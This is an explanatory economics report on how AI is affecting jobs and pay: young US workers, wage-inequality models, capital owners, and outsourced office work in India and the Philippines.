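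Hourly pay rose 3.0% over the year to November, the slowest rate since May 2021, while inflation was close to 4%, so the average worker's purchasing power fell by about 1%. In the second quarter of 2026, the labour share in American business fell to 52.8%, its lowest since the series began in 1947. Neither figure shows that AI is the cause. Pay growth was unusually fast after the pandemic and has been slowing to a normal rate, and the labour share had been falling for decades. Much of the recent hiring has also been in lower-paid industries such as restaurants and health care, which pulls down average pay.

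Few Americans believe that AI has cost them a job. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI and 9% credited AI with a promotion, as SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports. People can't always tell why they were dismissed or promoted, and the 3% leaves out people whose first job was never advertised, because they had no job to lose.

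### Students turn away from computing

Students' choices of subject have changed faster than the unemployment statistics. Enrolment in American computing programmes fell in autumn 2026, though computing was until recently one of the fastest-growing subjects.

Fear of AI may be one reason students are leaving computing degrees. Payroll records give that fear some basis, since young software developers are among the groups whose employment has fallen most. But the records only run to 2026, and someone who started a degree that autumn will look for work around 2030. If too many students leave, employers could face a shortage of programmers. Radiology had a shortage of doctors after Hinton's forecast, although the shortage had other causes as well. If AI learns to write and check software without help, the students who left will have avoided four years of training for a shrinking occupation.

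Fewer people are training as programmers, which makes the effect of AI harder to measure. From about 2030, this will be part of the reason there are fewer young programmers, and payroll records cannot show how much of the decline is due to weaker demand.

### Who has lost so far

Most of the measurable losses have fallen on people in their early twenties who would otherwise have started out in jobs exposed to AI. They include non-graduates, since the losses have occurred in customer service as well as software. Experienced staff in these occupations have kept their jobs, and some have probably gained from having AI do the work of an assistant.

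In the payroll data, employment has fallen more among young women than among young men, mainly because more young women work in exposed occupations. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, the number of women aged 22–25 has fallen by 4.5% a year since ChatGPT, compared with 2.5% for men. The losses are also larger in the West and Northeast than in the South and Midwest. In the states that use Claude most for their size, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs has fallen by about 19%.

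Employment of home health aides has risen faster among workers aged 22–25 than in any other age group. These jobs are hard to automate for now, but most graduates would earn much less in them than in an office career.

Factory robots have mostly hurt people without degrees who already had jobs, while AI has so far mostly hurt people about to start their careers. Neither group has received much targeted compensation. American unemployment insurance depends on past earnings, so people who have never had a job usually can't collect it.

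### What a missed first job costs later

The best evidence on how a bad start affects a career comes from people who graduated in recessions. In a study published in 2012, the economists Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz followed male college graduates in Canada. A typical recession, which raised unemployment by about 5 percentage points, cut graduates' earnings by about 9% at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. If it shrank steadily, the total loss would be a little under half a year's pay, or about $27,000 for someone who would have earned $60,000 a year.

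The graduates started at lower-paying firms and recovered mainly by moving to better ones. Those with the strongest prospects moved quickly, while those with the weakest could have permanently lower earnings.

American estimates of the losses are often larger than the Canadian ones. Lisa Kahn, who studied white men who left college between 1979 and 1989, found that each additional percentage point of unemployment lowered starting wages by 6–7%, and that wages were still about 2.5% lower 15 years later. Her sample was much smaller than the Canadian one, so her numbers are less certain. Hannes Schwandt and von Wachter studied everyone who entered the American labour market, with or without a degree, and found losses that lasted 10 to 15 years. People with little education lost the most, and government support made up for only part of the loss.

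These results are hard to apply to AI. In a recession nearly every industry cuts hiring, but young people's employment in jobs less exposed to AI grew by 10% after 2022. A graduate who can't become a programmer today has more alternatives than one who left college in 1982, which should make the early loss smaller.

The recovery could also be weaker than after a recession. Graduates who entered the job market in one caught up because firms started hiring again and they could move into the jobs they had missed. If AI has permanently reduced the number of junior positions, those jobs may not come back. People who miss them would also miss the years of practice through which office workers acquire tacit knowledge. Firms that save money by hiring fewer juniors today could then be short of experienced staff in the 2030s, unless AI can do that work too by then.

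## Which income groups would lose: models of the wage gap

Many of the office jobs that young Americans now find harder to get are well paid. If AI takes over more well-paid work, the gap between high and low earners could shrink, after decades in which automation widened it. Most of the recent models of AI and wages predict a smaller gap. They differ on how much low earners would gain, and some are consistent with the gap shrinking only because high earners lose.

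### Two stretches on a line of tasks

In their paper on low-skill and high-skill automation, Acemoglu and Restrepo rank every task in the economy from simplest to most complex. Both low-skill and high-skill workers can do these tasks, but the advantage of high-skill workers grows with complexity, so firms give them the complex tasks and give low-skill workers the simple ones. The dividing point is the task that costs the same whichever group does it.

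In most earlier models, machines took over a single stretch of this line. Acemoglu and Restrepo added a second stretch among the complex tasks and left tasks of medium complexity, including much construction work, to people. Robots and office software lengthen the first stretch, while AI that plans investments or diagnoses illness lengthens the second. Low-skill workers in this model include clerks and bookkeepers, so some automation of knowledge work is low-skill automation.

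An invented example shows what happens to pay. Suppose the economy has 100 equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them, so that buyers always spend the same amount on each. Machines do 20 tasks, low-skill workers do 40 and high-skill workers do 40. There are twice as many low-skill workers. Each group shares the income from its own tasks, so:

high-skill wage ÷ low-skill wage = (high-skill tasks ÷ low-skill tasks) × (low-skill workers ÷ high-skill workers)

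The ratio of high-skill to low-skill pay starts at 40/40 × 2 = 2. If machines take over ten low-skill tasks, it rises to 40/30 × 2, or about 2.7. If they take over ten high-skill tasks, it falls to 30/40 × 2 = 1.5. Total output does not appear in the formula because the productivity effect raises both groups' pay by the same percentage. Other elasticities change the numbers but not the direction of either shift.

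The example so far leaves out the ripple effect. Suppose the displaced professionals take over four of the low-skill workers' tasks. High-skill workers then have 34 tasks and low-skill workers 36, so the ratio falls only to 1.9. Whether anyone is better off depends on how much the machines add to output.

| Rise in output | Low-skill pay | High-skill pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −5.5% | −11% |
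| 15% | +3.5% | −2% |
| 20% | +8% | +2% |

The gap narrows equally in all three rows, but in the first, both groups are poorer. Output would rise by roughly 5% if machines did the ten tasks at 60% of the professionals' cost. A 15% rise would require machines that cost about a quarter as much as the professionals, and a 20% rise about a sixth.

Both groups can lose only while machines are still scarce and expensive. Total wages rise in the long run, so at least one group must then gain.

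The ripple effect disappears if machines have taken over all the tasks between the two groups, because the groups no longer compete. It is strongest when both groups are almost equally good at the tasks on the border, in which case the wage gap hardly changes. The gap therefore narrows most when displaced professionals have nothing else they can do nearly as well, and so bear most of the loss.

The narrowing of the wage gap also depends on professionals doing the tasks that AI takes over next. If less educated workers do those tasks, as in many call centres, automating them widens the gap, just as robots do.

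Acemoglu and Restrepo cite some evidence that ripple effects can start among highly educated workers. Beaudry, Green and Sand found that American demand for cognitive skills weakened after 2000 and that highly educated workers moved into less skilled jobs, pushing out less educated people. This happened long before generative AI, so it shows that professionals can move into less skilled work but not that AI is causing them to.

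### A model in which AI makes jobs easier

Althoff and Reichardt (2026) quantify the wage gap in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. In their model, AI can speed people up at a task (augmentation), do the task itself (automation) or lower the skill the task requires (simplification). For example, simplification lets a legal assistant draft a sound contract because the software supplies the missing knowledge.

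They fitted the model to the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979 and recorded their test scores, jobs and pay. They asked several language models to judge how AI could affect each of 19,530 tasks if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid. In the moderate case, AI saves workers about a quarter of their time on average and can do 22% of the tasks alone.

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, the 90-10 wage ratio falls by 24% with moderate progress, 13% with slow progress and 33% with rapid progress. Average wages rise by 28% in the moderate case. If someone near the top earns $60 an hour and someone near the bottom earns $15, a 24% fall would reduce the ratio of their wages from 4 to about 3. That could happen if their pay rose to $64 and $21, or if the higher wage fell to $45 and the lower stayed at $15. The model's result resembles the first example, because pay rises most at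 the bottom and hardly changes for the top 1%.

Nearly all of the narrowing comes from simplification. If a worker's skill falls one point short of what a task needs, on a scale from 1 to 7, productivity at that task drops by 4.3%. In the moderate case, the most common change from AI is a one-point drop in a requirement. Workers who had fallen short of that requirement can then do the work better and compete for jobs that had been out of reach. When Althoff and Reichardt removed simplification from their model, the wage gap widened slightly.

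The same mechanism explains why many growing occupations lose pay relative to others. Employment in architecture and engineering rises, but the average wage there falls because more people can do the jobs. Something similar happened to inventory clerks when computers took over the harder parts of their work.

Simplification also reduces learning, because people in the model learn by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them. Simplification alone lowers average wages by about 3%, while augmentation raises them by 22% and automation by 8%.

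Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep more of theirs. Degrees in engineering and architecture therefore gain value relative to degrees in law, politics and philosophy. Total pay rises by about 50% in construction and in building maintenance, and falls in office support and in business and financial jobs.

The forecast's assumptions about AI are its weakest part. Older language models, such as Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, rated how much easier AI would make each task. Althoff and Reichardt checked these ratings against experiments, in which less skilled workers usually gained most from AI, and against American job advertisements. Since 2022, advertisements have used less specialised language in the occupations that AI should simplify most, and the shift has accelerated. This supports the ratings, but employers may also ask for less expertise because they have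 shifted towards hiring junior or cheaper staff for other reasons.

The 28% rise in average wages, which assumes that everyone uses AI, is much less certain than the narrowing of the wage gap. Althoff and Reichardt also estimated, from surveys of who used AI at work in 2024, that adopting it costs the equivalent of roughly a quarter of a worker's output. With this cost included, the ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%, so some workers must lose roughly what others gain. Adoption should get cheaper as firms learn, so the rise in average wages will probably be between 0.3% and 28%.

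The model has no unemployment, so people who lose an occupation always find another, but switching costs them the equivalent of a 29% pay cut in the year they move. Results vary most among older workers, because they have built up skills for particular jobs and have less time to recover the cost of changing.

Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle find a much smaller effect on inequality using a simpler model, summarised in RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* In their model, language models raise real income by 8.7% on average and by about 9.3% for people who did not finish high school. Pay rises in every occupation, but least for administrative services workers and scientific technicians. Carpena and Galle extrapolated from experiments with management consultants to the whole economy, which is a large leap. They also found that pay would diverge more if people could not easily change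 jobs, because those who stayed in exposed occupations would bear more of the loss.

### People in the same job can gain or lose

Models that divide workers into two groups treat everyone in a group alike, but Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, give each worker a separate level of skill at each kind of task. They sorted about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 kinds and estimated people's skills from the jobs they chose and what they earned. Most jobs combine several kinds of task. In an earlier version of the study (Freund and Mann, 2025), workers spend more than half of their time on a single kind in only 2% of occupations.

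When AI takes over a task, people spend the time on the rest of the job. If the task took 20% of the day, another that took 40% now takes 50%. A worker's pay then depends more on how good they are at what remains:

change in pay from the new mix ≈ share of time the task took × (skill at the other tasks − skill at the automated task)

Skill here is the logarithm of productivity, so the result is roughly a percentage. Suppose clerks spend a fifth of their day processing records. A clerk who is 50% more productive at records than at the rest of the job loses about 8% of pay, while a colleague who is a third less productive at records gains about 8%, even though both have the same job title and AI exposure score. These figures leave out the general gain from cheaper production, which could raise both clerks' pay.

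For language models, this gives a curved relationship between exposure and gains. Workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average, because AI takes over tasks they were not especially good at. Workers in highly exposed occupations lose on average, because many of them chose the job for their skill at tasks AI now does.

In the 2025 version of Freund and Mann's paper, the people who lost most were specialists in processing information, who left their jobs for the next best option. In the 2026 version, which also lets prices change across the economy, the largest gains and losses both go to people who stay in highly exposed jobs. The losers stay because AI has also lowered what they could earn in the jobs they would most likely move to. If that is right, counting how many people leave an occupation will miss some of the worst losses.

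People who move into exposed occupations tend to gain. Someone who is good with customers but bad at paperwork can now take an office job that used to require skill at both.

McKay (2026), in *How much of your job will AI take over?*, explains why AI might affect colleagues less evenly than robots did. People differ more in how well they analyse records than in how well they do routine physical tasks, partly because learning to analyse records takes years of education or practice. An average for an occupation is therefore a less accurate guide to how any one worker will be affected by AI than by robots.

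Freund and Mann find that, across the whole wage distribution, low earners gain slightly more than high earners, with changes of only a few percent. In their model, AI lowers the reward for analytical skills, which are most common among high earners, and raises the reward for social skills and skilled manual work. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, the gap narrows because AI makes hard tasks easier. The agreement between two models with different mechanisms is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on the same survey of people who started work before most offices had personal computers.

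### Whether AI works alone or gives advice

Both forecasts depend on how employers use AI. Ide and Talamàs compare AI that can carry out projects alone with AI that can only advise people. Their model covers only knowledge work, and people in it differ in the share of problems they can solve without help, from 0 to 1. Less knowledgeable people carry out projects and take the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable ones.

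Suppose each project takes a day and each request for help takes half a day of the expert's time. Workers who can solve 80% of problems ask for help on a fifth of their projects, so one expert can support ten of them. Experts earn a lot because their knowledge applies to the work of many people.

Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with an AI that can solve 42.5% of problems and one that can solve 85%. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows how pay would change if people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, help takes half a day, and AI can work alone.

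| Worker | Basic AI (solves 42.5%) | Advanced AI (solves 85%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can solve no problems alone | −25% | +19% |
| Knows exactly as much as the AI | −26% | −15% |
| Can solve every problem alone | +27% | +27% |

Basic AI does routine projects, so it competes with the least knowledgeable workers. The best experts also switch to supervising AI, leaving weaker experts to help the people who still do routine work. Advanced AI can answer the least knowledgeable workers' questions cheaply, so they gain. The most knowledgeable workers gain in both cases because they can direct as many AI workers as their time allows. Anyone who knows exactly as much as the AI loses, because firms can rent the same knowledge.

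The ratio of the highest to the lowest pay rises from 4.4 to 7.5 with basic AI and to 4.7 with advanced AI, whereas Althoff and Reichardt found that the gap narrows.

If AI can only advise, the least knowledgeable benefit most, because someone who knows nothing could solve whatever the AI can solve. If the advice cost almost nothing, that person's pay would rise by at least 19% with basic AI and more than double with advanced AI. A rule that kept AI in an advisory role would narrow the wage gap, but total output would be lower than if AI could take on projects of its own.

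This distinction may explain why the evidence looks contradictory. In experiments, workers usually get an AI assistant, and the least skilled gain most. In payroll records from real firms since ChatGPT's release, young workers lost most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. These losses fit the case of basic AI that works alone. The model predicts that as AI improves, the least knowledgeable will start to gain and people with more knowledge will lose.

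That prediction depends on there being more projects than people and AI can handle together. In an extension of the model where computing power is so plentiful that projects run out, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The experts who still have jobs solve only the problems that AI cannot.

### Losses in the middle

The 90-10 ratio compares two points in the wage distribution, so it doesn't measure changes between them. Suppose a clerk earns $24 an hour, while workers at the 10th and 90th percentiles earn $15 and $60. If the clerk's pay falls to $20 and the other two wages stay the same, the ratio is still 4. Althoff and Reichardt forecast that total pay in office support will fall even though the average American wage rises by 28%. Many clerks in their model move to other work and may earn more, but in reality some would spend months looking for a new job.

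Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023) found that workers in the jobs most exposed to AI earned an average of $33 an hour in 2022, compared with $20 in the least exposed jobs. But men in highly exposed jobs earned $39 and women earned $28. Because so many women work as office clerks and assistants, their losses could fall closer to the middle of the pay range than men's.

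Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* reaches similar conclusions from records of how people use Claude. Women are more likely than men to work in highly exposed occupations. Highly educated workers are more exposed than others, and White and Asian workers are more exposed than Black and Hispanic workers. Padmanabhan (2026), in *AI job exposure highest among older, highly paid and educated workers*, reports that Anthropic's own study from March 2026 also found that the most exposed workers were more often older, female, educated and well paid.

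Many highly exposed workers have little money to fall back on, which these averages don't show. The San Francisco Fed's *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* counts more than 6 million highly exposed workers in lower-income households, a fifth of all highly exposed workers. They are more likely than average to do office and administrative support. They also tend to be older, more educated and better paid than other lower-income workers, so office jobs may keep some of these households from being poorer.

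Equitable Growth also found that a 1% increase in the use of AI to automate tasks goes with 2.3% lower hourly wages, while a 1% increase in the use of AI to support workers goes with 2.5% higher wages. These figures compare different occupations at about the same time, so they don't show that AI caused the differences in pay, many of which existed long before Claude. A 2.3% pay cut for each 1% increase in use would also be implausibly large as an effect of AI.

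One study of actual pay contradicts the forecast that low earners will gain. Edlich and Slok found that after 2023 pay grew 10.7% less in exposed occupations in the lowest-paid quarter of the pay distribution, with no detectable loss at the top. Few occupations in that quarter can have been highly exposed, so this is weak evidence against the models, but hardly any evidence from actual pay supports them either.

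### Owners of capital

Wage ratios also leave out income from shares, buildings and businesses. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $60 and owners receive $40. AI raises output to $110 but lowers the labour share from 60% to 54%. Workers now get $59.40, about 1% less than before, while owners get $50.60, or 26% more. The wage gap among workers could narrow at the same time. If machines did every essential task, the labour share would fall towards zero, and ownership would affect people's incomes more than any difference in pay.

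Acemoglu and Restrepo's long-run result depends on the assumption that savers supply as much capital as firms want at the old rate of return. Competition among machines then passes the whole gain on to workers. *Uneven Growth* (2022), by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, instead assumes that people must earn a higher return before they will hold much more wealth. When automation increases the demand for capital, the return rises and stays higher, so part of the gain goes to people who already own assets.

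The higher return also makes wealth more unequal, because people who save most of their income from capital get richer faster. Wages can stagnate, particularly at the bottom, where people have few assets. Moll and colleagues conclude that automation explains part of the growth in American income and wealth inequality since 1980, a period when most automation affected routine work. The mechanism does not depend on which tasks machines take over, so it should also apply to AI.

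Share ownership is much more concentrated than wages. According to Federal Reserve figures, the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of household-held shares, while the poorer half own about 1%. Senior professionals often both earn wages and own shares, so a lawyer who loses 10% of a salary but holds a large pension fund may still gain overall. A clerk with no savings can't offset a pay cut this way.

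Owners can lose too if AI companies compete fiercely, because customers may then get most of the gain and investors who paid too much for data centres would lose money. Althoff and Reichardt say their model leaves out capital income and business profits, so the wage gap could shrink as they forecast while the gap in total income grows.

### Would cheaper professionals help everyone else?

The economist Dean Baker, who co-founded the Center for Economic and Policy Research, argues that losses among highly paid professionals could be good for most workers. He set out much of this argument in *Rigged* (2016). American trade policy put factory workers in direct competition with much lower-paid workers abroad, while licensing and immigration rules protected doctors, dentists and lawyers from foreign competitors. American doctors earn far more than doctors in most other rich countries.

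On this view, the pay gap between professionals and manual workers comes partly from rules, as well as from skill and technology. Factory workers had to accept lower pay so that everyone could buy cheaper goods. If AI made medical and legal help cheaper, professionals would face the same kind of competition and everyone else would benefit as customers. Baker estimates that paying American doctors what doctors earn in other rich countries would save about $100 billion a year, nearly $800 per household.

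Savings of this kind matter most to people with little money. A saving of $1,000 a year is about 3% of pay for a home care aide who earns $34,000 and 0.3% for a lawyer who earns $340,000. Official wage ratios would miss this difference if they adjusted everyone's pay for the same average prices. Many people also go without a lawyer because they cannot afford one, and they would gain legal help.

Baker's argument about customers is sound, but it leaves the size of the gain uncertain. Joshua Gottlieb and colleagues used tax records to calculate that doctors' earnings make up about 9% of American health spending. Cutting doctors' pay by a third would reduce that spending by about 3%. Larger savings would have to come from using AI to do work in hospitals and insurers' offices, where many employees are clerks and aides on modest pay. Patients would benefit only if hospitals, insurers and AI companies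 passed the savings on.

The ripple effect is another objection to Baker's argument, because the customers who would gain from cheaper professional services are also workers. Lawyers and accountants who lost work could push down pay in administration, teaching or sales. In the example with 100 tasks, low-skill workers lose 5.5% when machines cost 60% as much as professionals, but gain 8% when machines cost about a sixth as much. His case is therefore strongest if AI makes professional services much cheaper.

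The most serious problem with Baker's forecast is that AI may reach professionals last. The United States has roughly a million doctors and 1.3 million lawyers, but more than 18 million people work in office and administrative support. Clerks have no licence to protect them, and they had lost work to computers before AI arrived. If licensing rules stay as they are, AI could cut clerks' pay while doctors and lawyers keep the gains from faster work. Baker proposes changing the rules, including the patents and copyrights that let owners of technology charge high prices, so his forecast is partly a proposal about what governments should do.

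### Losses by group

The table shows the likely losses for five groups. Some of the evidence on manual automation comes from measured effects of robots, while most of the evidence on AI comes from economic models.

| Group | If machines take over manual work | If AI takes over knowledge work | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-paid manual workers | Large losses of pay and jobs where machines arrive, which may spread to local shops and services | Probably a gain, unless many office workers move into manual jobs | Measured for robots in American towns. For AI, Althoff and Reichardt and Freund and Mann project gains, but neither model includes unemployment |
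| Clerical workers | Small direct losses, with some competition from displaced manual workers | Large losses for people who specialise in processing information, and gains for some who are good with customers | Measured for telephone operators and routine office work. For AI, a forecast by Althoff and Reichardt that total pay in office support will fall |
| Young graduates | Small direct losses, though American towns with more robots showed no offsetting gains for graduates | Fewer first jobs now, and possibly less chance to gain experience | Measured in payroll records since 2022, but economists dispute how much AI caused. The losses fit the case of basic AI in Ide and Talamàs |
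| Senior professionals | Little direct loss, and a gain from cheaper goods | Anything from large gains for the best experts to lasting losses for those whose knowledge AI can match | Models that disagree. Payroll records show no loss so far for experienced staff |
| Owners of capital | Usually a gain | Usually a gain, but losses for investors who overpay for AI | Measured rise in owners' share of income at Dutch firms with robots. For AI, mainly the theory of Moll and colleagues |

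## Outsourced office work in India and the Philippines

Most forecasts of who gains and who loses from AI cover a single country. If American clerks lose pay while American lawyers and shareholders gain, the government could in principle tax the winners and compensate the losers. But no similar arrangement exists for a call-centre agent in Manila who answers questions for an American bank, and the Philippine government can't tax what the bank saves by automating the work.

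Suppose an American bank pays a Philippine call centre $100 for work that AI can do for $40. The bank saves $60. The Philippines loses $100 of export income, and if the people who lived off the contract can earn only $50 in other jobs, the country is $50 poorer. World output rises by only $10, because Americans gain $60 and Filipinos lose $50.

### Why this work is easy to automate

A company that sends work abroad first has to describe it precisely. It writes scripts for phone calls, rules for processing claims and specifications for software, and it sets targets such as the number of problems an agent should solve in an hour. The work is also sent and returned by computer. An AI supplier can therefore start with written instructions, a measure of quality and often years of recorded examples. The client can switch to AI by letting the outsourcing contract expire, without dismissing any of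 its own staff.

*Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), by the Indian government's think tank NITI Aayog, describes chatbots that already handle most routine questions about orders, returns and refunds. In software, it reports productivity gains of 15–25% for writing code, documentation and testing, but no more than 10% for working out what the client needs. The overall gain was 10–20%, and as much as 50–60% for simple applications. These figures come from pilot projects that predate the 2026 models, so they are probably too low now.

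Low prices protect some of the work from automation. Philippine outsourcing firms earn about $21,300 a year per worker, or roughly $10 an hour, so to compete, an AI system has to cost less than that, including the cost of its mistakes. NITI Aayog notes that the payments company Klarna went back to hiring human agents after relying on chatbots made its service worse.

### How much the two countries depend on it

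India sells mostly software and IT support, while the Philippines sells mostly customer service. The Indian figures below come from the industry body Nasscom's yearly review, *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), except for the headcount, which comes from Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*, and the shares, which come from NITI Aayog's *India’s Technology Services* (2026). The Philippine figures come from *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* by the outsourcing industry association IBPAP, from AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, and from Cucio and Hennig's International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (2025).

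| | India (year to March 2026) | Philippines (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers | 5.95 million | 1.89 million |
| Revenue | $315 billion | $40.3 billion |
| Size relative to GDP | nearly 7% | 8.2% (2024) |
| Largest market | United States, almost 60% of exports | North America, about 70% of sales |

Counts of workers vary a lot by source. For 2021, the Philippine Statistics Authority found 849,058 people in the industry, while IBPAP counted 1.45 million. Changes over time within one series are therefore more reliable than any single total. In India, NITI Aayog puts technology services at 7.5–8 million workers in 2023.

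The jobs pay well by local standards. Philippine workers in information and communications earned an average of 43,676 pesos a month in 2024, twice the average for full-time workers, according to BusinessWorld's *PHL monthly full-time wage averages P21,544* (2025). Most call centres fall into a different category in official statistics, so their agents probably earn less. India's large IT firms have for years started most engineering graduates on roughly 25,000–33,000 rupees a month, while the country's average regular salaried worker earned about 21,000 in 2024.

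The United States has much less at stake. It buys roughly $150 billion of India's technology exports a year, and North America buys about $28 billion of Philippine services. Together these purchases equal about 0.6% of American GDP. By the rule based on Hulten's theorem, even free AI that did all of this work perfectly would add no more than that to American output. It could, however, end an industry that equals 7–8% of GDP in both India and the Philippines.

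### Philippine call centres

The Philippine industry has kept growing since ChatGPT was released. The table shows yearly growth, calculated from IBPAP's totals.

| Period | Jobs | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017–2019 (average) | 4% | 5% |
| 2020 | 2% | 1% |
| 2021–2024 (average) | 8% | 9% |
| 2025 | 4% | 6% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3% | 5% |

*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) dates the slowdown in hiring to the arrival of generative AI in late 2022. IBPAP's totals don't support this. Jobs grew by 8% in 2023 and 7% in 2024, and the slowdown in 2025 only returned growth to its pre-pandemic pace. The wider gap between revenue and jobs since 2025 is better evidence of automation, although higher prices or a shift to more specialised services could also explain it.

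Ammachchi reports that clients increasingly pay for results instead of hours. When AI speeds up its staff, a firm that bills by the hour loses revenue, while one that charges for each solved problem keeps the saving, at least until the client demands a lower price.

In a well-known experiment, AI assistance raised the number of problems that customer support agents solved per hour by 15%. At that rate, 87 agents can do the work of 100. Even if call centres passed the whole saving on to clients, the clients would have to buy 15% more support for all 100 agents to keep their jobs.

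In July 2026 IBPAP (2026) lowered its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to a projected range of 1.85 million to 2.14 million. The low end is below the number employed in 2025. The industry blamed AI and global competition, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). But the economist J.C. Punongbayan calculates in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the old target had come to require growth of 9.6% a year, compared with about 4% for the new best case. The cut was therefore partly a correction of an unrealistic plan.

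American politics also threatens outsourced jobs. Members of both parties in Congress back a bill to keep call centres in the United States, and the Federal Communications Commission has proposed rules with the same aim. Punongbayan suggests that clients may postpone expanding in the Philippines before any rule takes effect, which would slow hiring for a reason unrelated to AI.

Official statistics could also miss losses that have already happened. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without ending their employment. Ammachchi reports allegations that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 agents, and former employees say the cause was a lost contract with the telephone company Verizon. In The Manila Times' *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* (2026), an anonymous former employee of another outsourcing firm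 said that software had taken over his department's routine reports, that half the department had lost their jobs, and that the firm recorded these losses as ordinary redundancies. One account can't show how common this is. Nobody publishes the industry's employment by age, so nobody can check whether young Filipinos have lost out as young Americans seem to have.

### Indian IT firms

Growth in Indian technology services fell from 11–13% a year in 2020–2022 to 7–8% in 2022–2024, and the largest firms have since grown by only 3–5%. The world market slowed at about the same time. NITI Aayog blames weak economies, tariffs and the rising cost of American work visas as well as AI. The rating agency ICRA attributes slow growth and low hiring to weak demand and uncertainty about AI.

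Headcounts have recovered a little. The five largest firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The earlier figure was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the five, laid off nearly 20,000 people. TCS had 598,056 employees in September 2026, after three quarters of growth, according to Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026). Infosys had 332,542, only 551 more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). Revenue growth in the September quarter was also weak, at 2.3% for HCLTech, 0.5% for TCS and zero for Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian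 IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

The staffing firm Xpheno found instead that headcount had fallen by 3% in 2026 (Mathrubhumi, 2026, in Malayalam). Xpheno's data cover IT and engineering staff, so both results could be right if firms cut those roles and hired for others. The companies' own figures are the better source for total employment.

The losses seem to fall on different people than in the United States. Infosys recruited 8,000 new graduates in the half-year and plans to reach 20,000 by March 2027, while TCS expects to hire 25,000. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, says that layoffs exceed replacement hiring mainly among people with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and basic support. Indian graduates earn low wages, which may be why firms still hire them. Sharma's account is an impression, though, and the firms haven't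 published headcounts by experience that could confirm it.

The five firms also don't represent the whole industry. Nasscom estimates that the industry's revenue grew by 6.1% in the year to March 2026 and its workforce by 2.3%. Much of the growth came from global capability centres, which are offices that foreign companies run in India with their own staff. When a bank moves work from TCS to its own office in Bengaluru, TCS shrinks but the jobs stay in India.

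The think tank NITI Aayog forecasts that India's technology services workforce could shrink to 6 million by 2031 or grow to 10 million, and that customer service employment could fall from 2–2.5 million to 1.8 million or rise to 3.1 million. The higher figures assume that India adopts the training programme NITI Aayog proposes, so they are more a case for that programme than a prediction.

### Freelancers who sell their work online

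Freelancers have less protection than employees because a client can switch to AI between projects. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the job site Upwork in the months after ChatGPT was released. They found that freelancers in writing-related occupations got 2.0% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less (cited in Cucio and Hennig), so earnings per job fell by about 3%.

Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu measured demand instead, and found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, new advertisements for writing and coding work on a large freelancing site had fallen by 21% relative to those for work that is harder to automate. This drop is much larger than the loss on Upwork, partly because established freelancers lose less than newcomers when fewer advertisements appear. Dandan Qiao, Huaxia Rui and Qian Xiong found that translators lost work and earnings while web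 developers gained, so the effect on coders was still unclear.

All three studies cover early versions of ChatGPT, and AI has since become far better at writing and coding. They also follow freelancers around the world, so they can't show how much of the loss fell on workers in India or the Philippines.

### Exposure in rich and poor countries

Poorer countries have fewer office jobs for AI to affect. The IMF estimates that 40% of jobs worldwide and about 60% in advanced economies are exposed to AI (Georgieva, 2026, *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*). The figure for low-income countries is 23%, according to allAfrica's *Ai to Affect 60 Percent of Global Jobs* (2026). The International Labour Organization's 2025 estimates are lower, at 34% for high-income countries and 11% for low-income ones. The World Bank expects AI to transform 16.2% of jobs in developing countries (allAfrica, 2026,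 *L'intelligence artificielle pourrait transformer 16,2 % des emplois*). Each organisation defines exposure differently, but all three find less exposure in poorer countries.

The figure for poor countries is probably low mainly because a larger share of their people farm, build or sell goods in markets. Georgieva, who heads the IMF, attributes it to slower adoption of AI, but the IMF's scores compare an occupation's tasks with what AI can do, whether or not anyone in the country uses it. She also warns that the low figure doesn't mean poor countries are better protected.

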